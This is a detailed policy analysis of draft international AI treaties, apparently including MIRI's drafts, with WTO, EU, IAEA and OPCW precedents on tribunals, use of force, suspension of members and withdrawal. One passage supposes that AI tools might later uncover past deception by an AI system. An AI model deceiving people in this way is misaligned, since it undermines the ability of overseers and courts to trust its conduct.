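In 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, because it disliked his rulings. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By December 2019 only three members were left, and two of their terms ended on the 10th. The remaining member could not hear an appeal alone, and her term ended a year later. The Biden administration continued the block. By 2025 a group of 130 WTO members had proposed filling the seats more than 80 times, and the United States had refused each time.

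Panels still rule on cases, but a government that loses can file an appeal that nobody will hear. Members cannot adopt the panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so the loser has in effect regained the veto that the founders removed in 1995. Indonesia appealed in December 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same in January 2023 after losing cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs. About 30 appeals were pending by 2025.

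Some of the American complaints had merit. The judges missed their deadlines, and reasonable lawyers disagreed with the rulings on zeroing. The WTO also lacked a practical way to correct its judges. Three quarters of its members can adopt a binding interpretation of the rules, but they have never done so. Blocking appointments was the one remedy a dissatisfied member could use alone, and it disabled the court for everyone else.

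The collapse of the WTO's Appellate Body also supports the concern in the MIRI draft about what states do when no ruling comes. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate, without waiting for a final decision, against a country that appeals to the Appellate Body while it has no members.

### The interim arbitration arrangement

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and other WTO members created a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on a WTO rule that lets governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. MPIA members agree in advance to send appeals to three arbitrators from a pool of ten, and the three should decide within 90 days.

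By mid-2025 the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) had 57 members, counting the EU and its 27 states separately, accounting for more than half of world trade. Its arbitrators had decided two appeals, one in 2022 over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe and one in 2025 over Chinese court orders that restricted patent lawsuits in other countries. In the second case, a dispute about advanced technology, China accepted a ruling by arbitrators it could not veto.

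But the MPIA cannot bind the United States, India or Indonesia, which have not joined. Its members can still trade with each other under common rules even if the largest economy stays out. An AI treaty, by contrast, could not work without the United States or China.

### Appointing judges whom no state can block

The WTO's experience suggests that an AI tribunal needs a way to replace judges when a powerful member objects. Other courts have found several.

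| Court | Who appoints the judges | What happens if states cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| WTO Appellate Body | All WTO members, by consensus | The seat stays empty |
| EU Court of Justice | All 27 national governments, by agreement | The old judge stays until a successor arrives |
| ICJ | Majorities in the UN General Assembly and Security Council, without vetoes | The old judge stays until a successor arrives |
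| Arbitration under the UN law of the sea | Each side picks one arbitrator, and they agree on three more | The president of a standing sea tribunal appoints them |

The EU's governments appoint judges by unanimous agreement, much as the WTO's do, but a single government gains little by blocking a successor because the existing judge remains in office. The Appellate Body might have survived with the same rule. The United States objected to judges serving after their terms had expired, but the founders could have answered that objection by writing the rule into the treaty.

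An AI treaty could have the conference of all members elect judges by a two-thirds majority, with each judge serving until a successor takes office. It could also make a first ruling final if nobody is available to hear an appeal within 60 days. As another remedy for dissatisfied states, it could let a large majority of members overturn the court's interpretation for future cases. Such a vote would be difficult to use under the November draft, which gives votes only to the United States and China. If those two appointed the judges by consensus, either could block appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

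Rules for appointing arbitrators cannot make a state obey a ruling. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea, and China refused to take part. The president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed four of the five arbitrators, and in 2016 they ruled largely for the Philippines. China rejected the ruling and kept its bases.

The larger difficulty is that the United States and China may never accept a strong tribunal. By 2025 Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, meaning that other states could normally sue it there without first getting its consent. The United States withdrew its own acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels. But it also helped to create the WTO's compulsory system and took part in it for two decades, winning most of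 the cases it brought. The United States might accept an AI tribunal if it expected to bring more cases than it faced.

### Complaints by companies and individuals

Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, whereas in the EU companies and individuals can also sue the central institutions. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them ask the EU's courts to annul decisions addressed to them and some other measures that affect them directly. They normally have two months to file. The case goes first to the General Court, and the loser can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU may have to pay compensation if an institution's breach of the law is serious enough and causes damage.

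These rights already apply to AI. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for breaking the AI Act, and Article 101 lets the Court cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, is closer to what an AI agency might do. In 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put him on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or heard his side. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze, even though the Security Council had required it, but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU then listed him again, and he finally won in 2013.

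Kadi's case suggests that European companies might be able to challenge an AI agency's orders even if the treaty gives them no appeal. If the ISIA ordered France to confiscate a company's chips, and the EU carried out the order through its own law, the company could challenge that law in the EU's courts. A company in a country with weaker courts would not have this protection. A judge might also forbid European governments to do what the treaty requires.

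A court can review an order to stop a dangerous project without letting the project continue or exposing secrets. In the EU, filing a case does not suspend the measure unless the judges order it, so a data centre could stay closed while its owner challenged the closure. The General Court's rules also allow judges, in exceptional cases, to examine security evidence that the other side sees only in summary. The main drawback is delay. Kadi waited almost seven years for his first victory, and an AI company's chips would be obsolete if it took that long to win them back.

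The complete treaty texts offer nothing comparable. The 2023 compute-cap treaty covers disputes between states, and Article XI of both MIRI drafts lets only a member state bring a complaint. This restriction weakens the drafts' protection of whistleblowers, because both treat retaliation against a whistleblower as a violation for the council to handle under Article XI. If the Chinese government imprisoned an engineer for reporting a secret data centre, another government would have to bring the complaint, and under the November draft, China could veto the result.

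The CIGI adjudicator might hear private claims from countries without adequate liability laws, although the proposal does not mention claims against the agency. A reader commenting on the online summary of *A Narrow Path* suggests something closer to the EU model. The regulator would control the switch that shuts down a dangerous AI system, and companies could sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The threat of a large bill could make officials more careful, but it could also make them hesitate in a real emergency. The agency could reduce this hesitation by paying compensation from its own budget and never holding officials personally liable for honest mistakes.

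An earlier proposal, *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), would have national or EU courts handle most cases against private parties. A specialised agency with its own adjudication body could deal with states that failed to prevent violations. Lower courts could ask the international adjudicators for an opinion on new questions, much as national judges in the EU pause a case to ask the Court of Justice what EU law means. Companies would start in a court they already know, and the referrals would make judges in different countries more likely to read the treaty the same way.

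The proposal would also let the adjudicators change their judgments later, for example if better AI tools uncovered past deception by an AI system. This makes sense for a technology whose effects may take years to appear. But a developer who had won a case could then lose it years later, so the treaty would need to specify what new evidence could reopen a case.

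## Enforcement and the use of force

A government may ignore a ruling against it, or act against a suspected secret project without waiting for a ruling. Article XII of both MIRI drafts lets a single state sabotage, seize or bomb another country's AI hardware if it has evidence that someone there is building superintelligence. The drafts call these measures Protective Actions. Article XII limits them in several ways, but the attacking state usually decides whether it has respected those limits.

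### What Article XII permits

Article XII of the September draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lets any member state take a Protective Action alone, without a council vote or a request from the ISIA. The acting state must have "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to. It can rely on its own intelligence and does not have to show it to anyone before acting.

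The target may be a government, company or private group, in a member state or outside the treaty. The listed means include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing chip clusters, taking military action against AI hardware, and physically damaging particular facilities. Except in emergencies, states must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI describes escalating from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

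Both drafts presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the evidence doesn't have to concern superintelligence itself. The draft by Scher and colleagues also bans further training of an existing model (*post-training*) above 10^23 FLOP. A university group that spent three months adapting a freely downloadable model on 16 H100 chips could therefore become a target.

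The drafters base Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an armed attack, and nobody can say how soon one might follow. The drafters would reply that waiting makes no sense if the attack would kill everyone. Even if they are right about the danger, their treaty cannot by itself change the law on the use of force. Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties, and countries that never joined have not consented to Article XII. The drafters also cite Chapter VII of the Charter as a precedent, but it gives the Security Council, not individual states, the power to use force.

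### The written limits

The September draft sets six main limits on Protective Actions.

| Limit | Who applies it during the action |
|---|---|
| Last resort, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" | Acting state |
| Necessary and proportionate | Acting state |
| Least possible harm to civilians, "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" | Acting state |
| Public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping | Acting state, as soon as security permits |
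| No annexation, permanent occupation, regime change or resource extraction | Acting state |
| An end once the threat is gone | ISIA or acting state |

The exception for urgent cases nearly cancels the rule that force must be a last resort. With 10,000 H100s, a company could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 28 hours. The accused government has 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint, and sanctions take months to have an effect. A state could therefore call almost any large illegal run urgent.

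But a training run that barely exceeds the limit is not an emergency, even by the drafters' account. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they do not expect systems trained at that scale to be dangerous with current algorithms. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that much compute, according to estimates cited by MIRI. A sensible treaty would set a second, much higher threshold for the use of force and rely on inspections and sanctions below it. The drafters could lower that threshold as algorithms improved.

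The proportionality requirement is also weaker than it looks. Proportionality normally means weighing the harm an attack causes against the threat it removes. The September notes compare the danger of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If the threat is that large, a state could call almost any number of deaths proportionate. The rule on civilian harm is no firmer, because "mission requirements" can override it. The laws of war are stricter, since they forbid an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, whatever the mission requires.

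Under Article V of the November draft, states should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computers. This might reduce the harm from a strike, which would be less likely to destroy a bank's records along with the chips. But the same article requires every state to register the location, type and quantity of its large chip clusters and to update the list at least every 90 days. The CTB must share the register with the United States and China, so both would have a current list of targets.

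### A strike between rivals

The limits might fail between two members such as India and Pakistan, which exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. In a hypothetical case, Indian intelligence finds a new building near Lahore with its own power station and concludes that it contains 10,000 AI chips. Pakistan has not declared the site. India destroys it overnight and says publicly the next morning that the building hosted an illegal training run and that the operation is over. Pakistan replies that the building was a military communications centre. The wreckage may not show which account is true, and India can withhold its evidence to protect its sources.

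Under Article XII, Pakistan and every other member have promised not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. Pakistan would deny that the strike was measured, but the article does not specify who decides this before the council reviews the strike. The promise therefore protects an honest attacker only if the victim believes the accusation. It could also discourage third countries from penalising a dishonest attacker.

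If India instead kept bombing similar buildings for weeks, it would have to stop once the ISIA certified that the activities had ceased, or once someone verified that the chips had been surrendered or destroyed. It could also stop when it judged that the threat was over. If Pakistan kept inspectors out because it feared they would choose the next targets, the ISIA could not certify anything, and India alone would decide when the campaign ended. The draft also bans only *permanent* occupation, so India could hold the site for as long as it claimed the threat remained.

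### Review by the council

The Executive Council must review every Protective Action and report to the conference of all members, but the draft sets no deadline. If the council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the same remedies as in an ordinary dispute, and could recommend Protective Actions against India. None of these remedies would compensate Pakistan for the building or the people killed in it.

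As in ordinary disputes, no rule stops the acting state from voting on its own action. If India held a council seat, it and five allies could also prevent any finding by boycotting the meeting. A revised draft could require the acting state and its target to recuse themselves, set a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and treat an action as unjustified unless the council approves it by then. The acting state would then have to persuade the council, because blocking a decision would leave its action unjustified.

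Article XII of the November draft is almost identical, but the United States and China alone conduct the review, and they must agree on any finding. If the United States bombed a data centre in Brazil, it could veto a finding against itself. Brazil could complain at the review conference to which all members are invited, but the conference meets only every three years and has no power under the draft to overturn a veto. An action must stop when "the coalition" certifies that the dangerous activities have ceased. If that certification requires consensus, the United States could also prolong its attack by withholding agreement.

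Both founders have nuclear weapons, so neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres. Article XII would mostly threaten countries that have no seat on the November council and cannot strike back.

*A Narrow Path* puts more emphasis on enforcement inside each country. In its first phase, national regulators would license large models and police developers, with an international treaty to support them. Its executive summary has no counterpart to Article XII, so it does not give governments a ready-made justification for war. But it also leaves open what the other members would do if a government protected an illegal project instead of closing it.

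### Why the drafters wrote it down

The drafters concede in the September notes that a treaty could leave out any mention of force, as similar agreements often do. They include it because they think the threat of force would keep states from cheating. A government that knows others will destroy an illegal data centre has less reason to build one. They also argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, and that mentioning force lets the treaty define when its use is acceptable. According to MIRI's summary, other parts of the agreement, such as verification and an orderly way to withdraw, are meant to make military conflict less likely.

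A treaty's silence on the use of force does not prevent attacks. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and claimed self-defence, although no treaty authorised the strike. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously but imposed no sanctions. A rule requiring Israel to publish its aims and stop once stated conditions were met would at least have given other governments a standard to hold it to.

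But Article XII's promise of no reprisals would also remove some of what now discourages attacks. A government planning a strike today has to expect retaliation, sanctions and isolation, which deter dishonest attacks as well as justified ones. The promise serves a serious purpose, which is to prevent one strike on a data centre from becoming a war between great powers. The treaty could keep most of this benefit by applying the promise only after the council has upheld the action. A government under attack would probably ignore a promise that applied sooner.

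The threat of force may also encourage the race it is meant to prevent. As MIRI acknowledges in its post on non-members, a state that expects to finish before others can stop it may decide to take the risk. Other states might then leave the agreement and join the race if they doubted sabotage would work. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan increases this danger by leaving existing chips in use, because a cheating state could move quickly and leave others little time to react. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheating state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The plan keeps the chips because people would still want existing AI services, but this makes it more tempting for states to strike early on weak evidence.

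Attacks can also drive a programme into secrecy. After the bombing of Osirak, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about how much the attack caused this. The drafts also cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the damaged machines and later expanded its enrichment, and the worm spread to computers in many other countries. Sabotage may therefore delay a programme, which is valuable if a dangerous training run is about to finish, but it doesn't end one that a government is determined to continue.

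### What the IAEA can do

The IAEA has no power comparable to Protective Actions. Under its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off technical assistance, demand the return of materials and equipment, and suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and each of its permanent members has a veto.

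This division of labour has a mixed record. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the next year. The resulting UN sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its programme in return for relief from most of those sanctions. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, but the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its arsenal despite sanctions. The MIRI drafters concede that the consequences were not enough to stop North Korea. They would not leave enforcement to the Security Council because they regard one such failure as intolerable for superintelligence.

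### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 31 May 2025, the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, reported to the Board that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work at three sites until the early 2000s. He also reported a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. On 12 June the Board adopted a finding of non-compliance, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain the undeclared material and activities. The Board did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb, and it has no power to authorise an attack.

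Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day. The United States joined on 22 June, striking the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

Iran accused Grossi of preparing the ground for the war with a biased report, and of failing to condemn the attacks. Grossi answered that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and that any decision to use force was political and his report could not justify it. MIRI's post on non-members nevertheless treats it as settled that Iran is trying to develop nuclear weapons, and cites the repeated sabotage of its programme as a model for dealing with illegal AI projects.

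Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law that took effect on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left within days. Some began returning to undamaged sites in late August. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that arrangement in November, after the Board demanded information about the bombed sites and the enriched uranium. The agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the war began, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, but it could no longer verify where that uranium was. Inspectors had still not regained access to the bombed enrichment plants when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

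The dates alone don't show that the Board's finding caused the first attack. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the vote. President Donald Trump's 60-day deadline for negotiations with Iran also expired on the day of the vote. The finding may have affected the timing or made the strikes easier to justify, but Israel might well have attacked without it. The dates also don't show that the agency acted for Israel, since an accurate report can be as useful to an attacker as a biased one.

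The evidence that the attacks damaged verification is stronger. Iran had restricted inspections since 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022, so access was poor before the war. But inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran's law suspending cooperation was an explicit response to the strikes. An AI agency would face the same difficulty under Article XII, because inspectors would have to certify that a threat is gone just after an attack had given the target a reason to exclude them.

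It would also be easier to accuse the ISIA than the IAEA of having helped an attacker. The ISIA's council can find a violation and recommend Protective Actions in the same decision, whereas the IAEA's Board can impose only measures such as cutting off assistance and must leave any use of force to the Security Council. A state that expected such a recommendation would have good reason to suspect the inspectors of gathering information for an attack. Removing the council's power to recommend force would not delay other states, because Article XII already lets them act without a recommendation.

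## Suspending or expelling a member state

Short of recommending force, a council could punish a violator by taking away its vote or ending its membership, but neither MIRI draft has a clause for either penalty. In most international organisations, a state that loses its membership loses a voice and some services, but under these two drafts it would also lose the right to run an AI industry.

### What an expelled state would lose

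Both drafts reserve powerful AI chips for members. Under Article VI, the agency would normally refuse permission to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell non-members ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre technology or finer, including those in modern phones and laptops. An expelled state could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, but the notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that members could ban this too.

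A majority could use these rules to expel a commercial rival. For example, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a component of nearly all advanced AI chips. They compete mainly with the American company Micron, and the Chinese company CXMT wants to enter the market. If other governments declared South Korea a violator and expelled it, its factories could no longer buy Dutch lithography machines, and American and Chinese companies could take their customers.

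The opposite abuse occurs when a state violates the treaty but keeps its vote. Suppose the ISIA's council finds that Russia has secretly trained a model with 10^25 FLOP. Russia would keep its permanent seat and could vote on the next inspection of its own territory and on who runs the agency. A violator with an elected seat would at least face an election in the conference within two years.

The problem is worse in the November draft by Scher and colleagues, because the CTB must give the United States and China all the information it receives, with no exception for a founder that breaks the rules. If the United States gave the CTB evidence of a secret Chinese data centre, the CTB would have to pass that evidence to China, which could move the chips before inspectors arrived. American officials would probably withhold such evidence from the CTB.

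### Whether the drafts allow it anyway

Article XI of the September draft does not list suspension among the penalties for a violation. But the list begins with "may include", so a majority could claim that suspension is also allowed as a reprimand. The accused state could reply that Article III gives each council member a vote, and that Article XIV requires an amendment for fundamental changes to voting procedures. That state could block the amendment on its own. The draft does not settle which side is right.

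The council may not need to settle the question of expulsion, because it can vote by simple majority to make a state surrender its AI hardware. The ISIA can then refuse to authorise replacements, since chip sales between members have only a "presumption of approval". Sales of chipmaking machines have no such presumption, and the ISIA must consider whether the buyer might leave the treaty. A state could therefore lose its AI industry while remaining a member, so a strict rule on expulsion would protect it only if the rule also covered these measures.

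If a simple majority could suspend members, it could turn itself into a two-thirds majority. Suppose eight of the fifteen council members form a bloc and suspend three of their seven opponents. If the ISIA leaves suspended members out of its totals, the bloc's eight votes are now exactly two thirds of twelve. The bloc could then appoint the director-general, exempt its own companies from the training limits, and hold meetings without anyone else.

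Under the November draft, the United States and China can amend the agreement by themselves, so they could adopt an expulsion clause and use it the same day. They could not use it against each other, because each has a veto. Article VII also gives them a way to act without expelling anyone. Its list of verification methods includes hardware that would let the council disable chips remotely "if compliance cannot be verified". The council would not have to find a violation first, and the owner would have no right to a hearing. This hardware isn't ready, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

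Miotti's list of topics for the closing articles of the 2023 compute-cap treaty includes disputes, ratification, withdrawal and official languages, but not suspension. Members would have to rely on the general law of treaties. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other members end a treaty with a state that has seriously broken it, but only if they all agree, so a single ally could block an expulsion. Expulsion would also achieve little, because it would mainly free the violator from the ban, and the treaty gives members no supply of chips to lose.

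The MIRI drafts share part of this problem. An expelled state would no longer have to declare its data centres or admit inspectors, so the agency would know less about that state than about members it trusted more. The other members could still deny it chips or attack its facilities, but they would have to choose their targets without information from inspections. Suspending a state's rights while keeping its duties in force would avoid this.

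Under the outline proposals, a state that lost its membership would face other consequences. A state that lost its IAIO certificate would face import bans and perhaps a chip embargo. The political council in the CIGI convention could presumably use suspension as a penalty. A state expelled under TAISC or *A Narrow Path* could lose its share in the joint laboratory. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a suspended country's safety institute could have no say when the others decide whether to pause a model.

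### How existing organisations suspend members

None of the four bodies below has a general power to expel a member for breaking its rules.

| Body | Heaviest penalty for a member | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Suspension of membership rights | The Board, then two thirds of those voting in the General Conference |
| OPCW | Suspension of membership rights | The Executive Council, then two thirds of those voting in the conference |
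| EU | Suspension of certain rights, including the vote on EU laws | All other governments and the European Parliament, then a large majority of governments to set the penalty |
| WTO | No suspension of membership | Not applicable |

Article XIX of the IAEA's statute allows suspension only for members that have "persistently violated" the statute or their agreements with the agency. The Board can only recommend suspension. A member also loses its vote automatically if it falls two years behind on its payments. As of 2025, the General Conference had never suspended a member for violations, but members had found other ways to exclude governments they opposed.

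In June 1977 the Board gave the seat for Africa's most technologically advanced country to Egypt instead of South Africa, whose nuclear industry was far more advanced. Many governments objected to apartheid and suspected that South Africa wanted a bomb. Two months later, a Soviet satellite photographed what appeared to be a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The suspicion was sound, but the Board had used a technical criterion to make a political decision, and South Africa went on to build six bombs.

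The threat of formal suspension may have had more effect. In 1987 the Board recommended suspending South Africa. Just before the General Conference met, President P. W. Botha announced that his government was willing to discuss joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the conference postponed its decision. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, after dismantling its bombs, and returned to the Board in the mid-1990s. The end of the Cold War and of apartheid probably mattered more than anything the IAEA did, since Botha's announcement committed him to very little.

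Israel's case shows how a simple majority can get around a two-thirds rule. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, its opponents tried to suspend it at the 1982 General Conference but fell short of two thirds. The conference then rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, the documents that prove a delegate represents a government, by 41 votes to 39. The United States walked out and stopped taking part in the agency's work for several months. The ISIA's conference would have the same loophole unless its rules limited disputes over credentials to whether the documents were genuine.

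The OPCW has the most useful precedent. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the OPCW's conference suspend the rights of a state that has ignored a request to correct a breach, and MIRI cites this article as a source for its own list of penalties. Article VIII forbids expelling a member state. The MIRI drafts include neither rule.

In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in 2017 and to resolve gaps in its account of its weapons. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office. Syria was still legally bound to obey the convention and admit inspectors, and the decision listed the steps that would restore its rights. The suspension did not make Syria's government cooperate, but it stopped a violator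 from helping to run the organisation.

### Trade penalties without expulsion

The WTO has no rule for suspending or expelling a member that breaks its obligations. Its closest provision concerns amendments. If a state refuses to accept certain changes to the rules, three quarters of the members can make it choose between leaving and asking for their consent to stay. The members have never used this provision.

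After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU, Canada and others withdrew from Russia the equal tariff treatment that WTO members normally owe each other, defending this under the WTO's national security exception. Russia kept its membership and its power to block decisions that need consensus. Each government could decide for itself how much trade to cut without winning a vote, but nobody reviewed the evidence beforehand. An AI treaty that left suspension to individual governments would have the same weakness. The United States could cut off a rival's chips by calling it a violator, and the rival would have no forum to respond in first.

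### Article 7 and Hungary

Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU can suspend a government's voting rights for a "serious and persistent" breach of the union's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. The other governments must agree unanimously that the breach exists, and the accused government may submit observations but has no vote. An earlier stage, which only declares a clear risk of a breach, needs the agreement of four fifths of them. A suspended state remains bound by EU law, and the governments must consider how the suspension would affect people and companies.

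The European Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, mainly over political control of its courts. The European Parliament began one against Hungary in September 2018, over concerns including its courts, media and universities. Each government promised to veto penalties against the other, so the final stage had no chance of succeeding in either case. The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, after voters elected a new government that promised reforms. By then Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, had said he would protect Hungary. By the end of 2025, ministers had held at least eight hearings on Hungary without voting even on the earlier stage.

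Withholding money worked better because it didn't need unanimity. A 2020 law lets a qualified majority of governments, the threshold for most EU laws, freeze funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. Hungary and Poland challenged the law, and the Court of Justice upheld it in February 2022. That December, the governments froze about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary. The Commission also held back other money under separate rules. Hungary passed some court reforms in 2023 to recover part of the funds. At the end of 2024, it permanently lost about €1 billion because it had not met other conditions in time.

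But officials can trade withheld money for votes. In December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion to Hungary the day before a summit at which Hungary was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence. The European Parliament disagreed and sued the Commission. Similarly, if the ISIA were withholding chips from a council member whose vote it needed, the director-general might release them in exchange for the vote and claim that the member's compliance had improved.

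### What a usable clause would need

The ISIA could adopt the OPCW's rule that no state loses its membership, and allow only the suspension of rights. The clause should name the grounds for suspension, such as refusing an approved inspection or failing to stop an illegal training run by a deadline. A disagreement over trade or a state's form of government would not qualify. The same procedure should apply when the agency wants to confiscate a country's chips or cut off its supply for more than a few weeks, since these measures do more damage than the loss of a vote.

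Two thirds of the council, excluding the accused state, could recommend suspension, and two thirds of those voting in the conference could approve it. At the ISIA, ten of the other fourteen council members would have to agree, so a bloc of eight could not start removing its opponents. The agency should also keep counting suspended seats when it later calculates two-thirds majorities. If three members lost their votes, the remaining twelve would still need ten votes to choose a director-general.

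The accused state should see the evidence, or a summary that protects the sources, and answer it before a panel with no council members. A short court review would be possible even in urgent cases. Under Article 7, a suspended state has one month to ask the EU's Court of Justice to check whether the other governments followed the procedure, and the Court then has one month to rule.

A suspension could lapse after six months unless both bodies renewed it, so that a majority could not exclude a rival indefinitely by doing nothing. The decision should list the steps that would end the suspension sooner, such as surrendering undeclared chips or admitting inspectors to a particular site. Technical staff could certify each step, and the suspended state could appeal if they delayed. Otherwise a state that had corrected the violation would still depend on its competitors' votes.

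None of these voting rules would work in the November design, because the United States and China can each veto a suspension. That agreement would need a penalty that takes effect without a vote, like the IAEA's rule on unpaid contributions. For example, if either founder refused to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a credible request, the CTB could automatically stop sending it other countries' data until it let the inspectors in. The two governments would have to agree, before any dispute arose, on someone independent to judge whether a request was credible.

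## Withdrawal, expiry dates and periodic review

A government that keeps losing votes and rulings can still leave the organisation. If its departure would deprive the other members of money, information or chips, they have a reason to treat it fairly while it stays. An expiry date has a similar effect, because officials who want to keep their powers must satisfy the governments that decide whether to renew those powers. Regular reviews are a milder restraint that lets members correct a bad rule before anyone leaves over it.

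None of the three complete AI treaty texts has an expiry date. They differ most in what a departing state has to give up. The table includes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for comparison.

| Treaty | Expiry date | Notice to leave | What the leaver gives up | Review | Who must accept an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 MIRI draft | None | 12 months | Chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Every 3 years | Every member |
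| November 2025 MIRI draft | None | 12 months | Chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Every 3 years | United States and China |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | None | 6 months, with reasons | Nothing | At least yearly | No procedure |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A decision after 25 years | 3 months, with reasons | Nothing | About every 5 years | A majority that includes the nuclear-weapon states and the IAEA's Board |

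### What a departing state gives up

Article XV of the September draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. The member does not have to explain its reasons, and nobody can overrule its decision. It could therefore withdraw over the agency's own misconduct, such as an inspector's theft of a company's secrets.

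The conditions for leaving are much harsher. During the 12 months' notice, the departing state must help the ISIA certify that the state will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either transfer all clusters larger than 16 H100 chips and its equipment for making advanced chips to "ISIA-approved control" or permanently disable them. Advanced chips include ordinary phone processors, as in the draft's export rules. Other states may still take Protective Actions against a former member if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

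If South Korea left because the council kept favouring foreign chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix would have to give up most of their production lines. Semiconductors made up about a fifth of the country's exports in 2024. A Korean company with 100,000 H100s would also lose about $3 billion of hardware, based on the price MIRI gives for a 16-chip cluster. Article XV provides no compensation and does not stop the ISIA from placing the chips under a competitor's control.

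The article does not make the ISIA's certificate a condition of withdrawal. South Korea's withdrawal would take effect after 12 months even if the country had kept its machines, but other states might then treat the missing certificate as evidence against it.

### Whether the threat to leave restrains the agency

For most states, a threat to withdraw is barely credible. A government that objected to unfair inspections would be threatening to dismantle its own AI industry unless the inspections stopped. The other members might gain from its departure, since they would lose a competitor and could receive its chips. A council majority in that position has little reason to make concessions.

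The United States is an exception because it hosts more AI computing than any other country, and no other member could force it to surrender its chips. MIRI argues that a coalition can hold back countries outside the agreement if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. If the United States left, the coalition would lose control of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print those chips, so the Netherlands has some of the same leverage, but other members could punish it much more easily.

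The right to withdraw therefore protects powerful states best. The problem is worse in the November draft by Scher and colleagues, which has nearly the same terms but has the United States and China supervise withdrawals and approve who receives the chips. Those two governments have the least need for the right to withdraw, since each can veto the council's decisions. The other members have no vote, so withdrawal is their strongest formal means of resistance, but they would lose all their large AI clusters if they used it.

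The drafters deliberately made withdrawal difficult because they fear that if one country left and raced to build superintelligence, others might follow. They also hope that other countries would have less reason to attack a state without AI hardware. They acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

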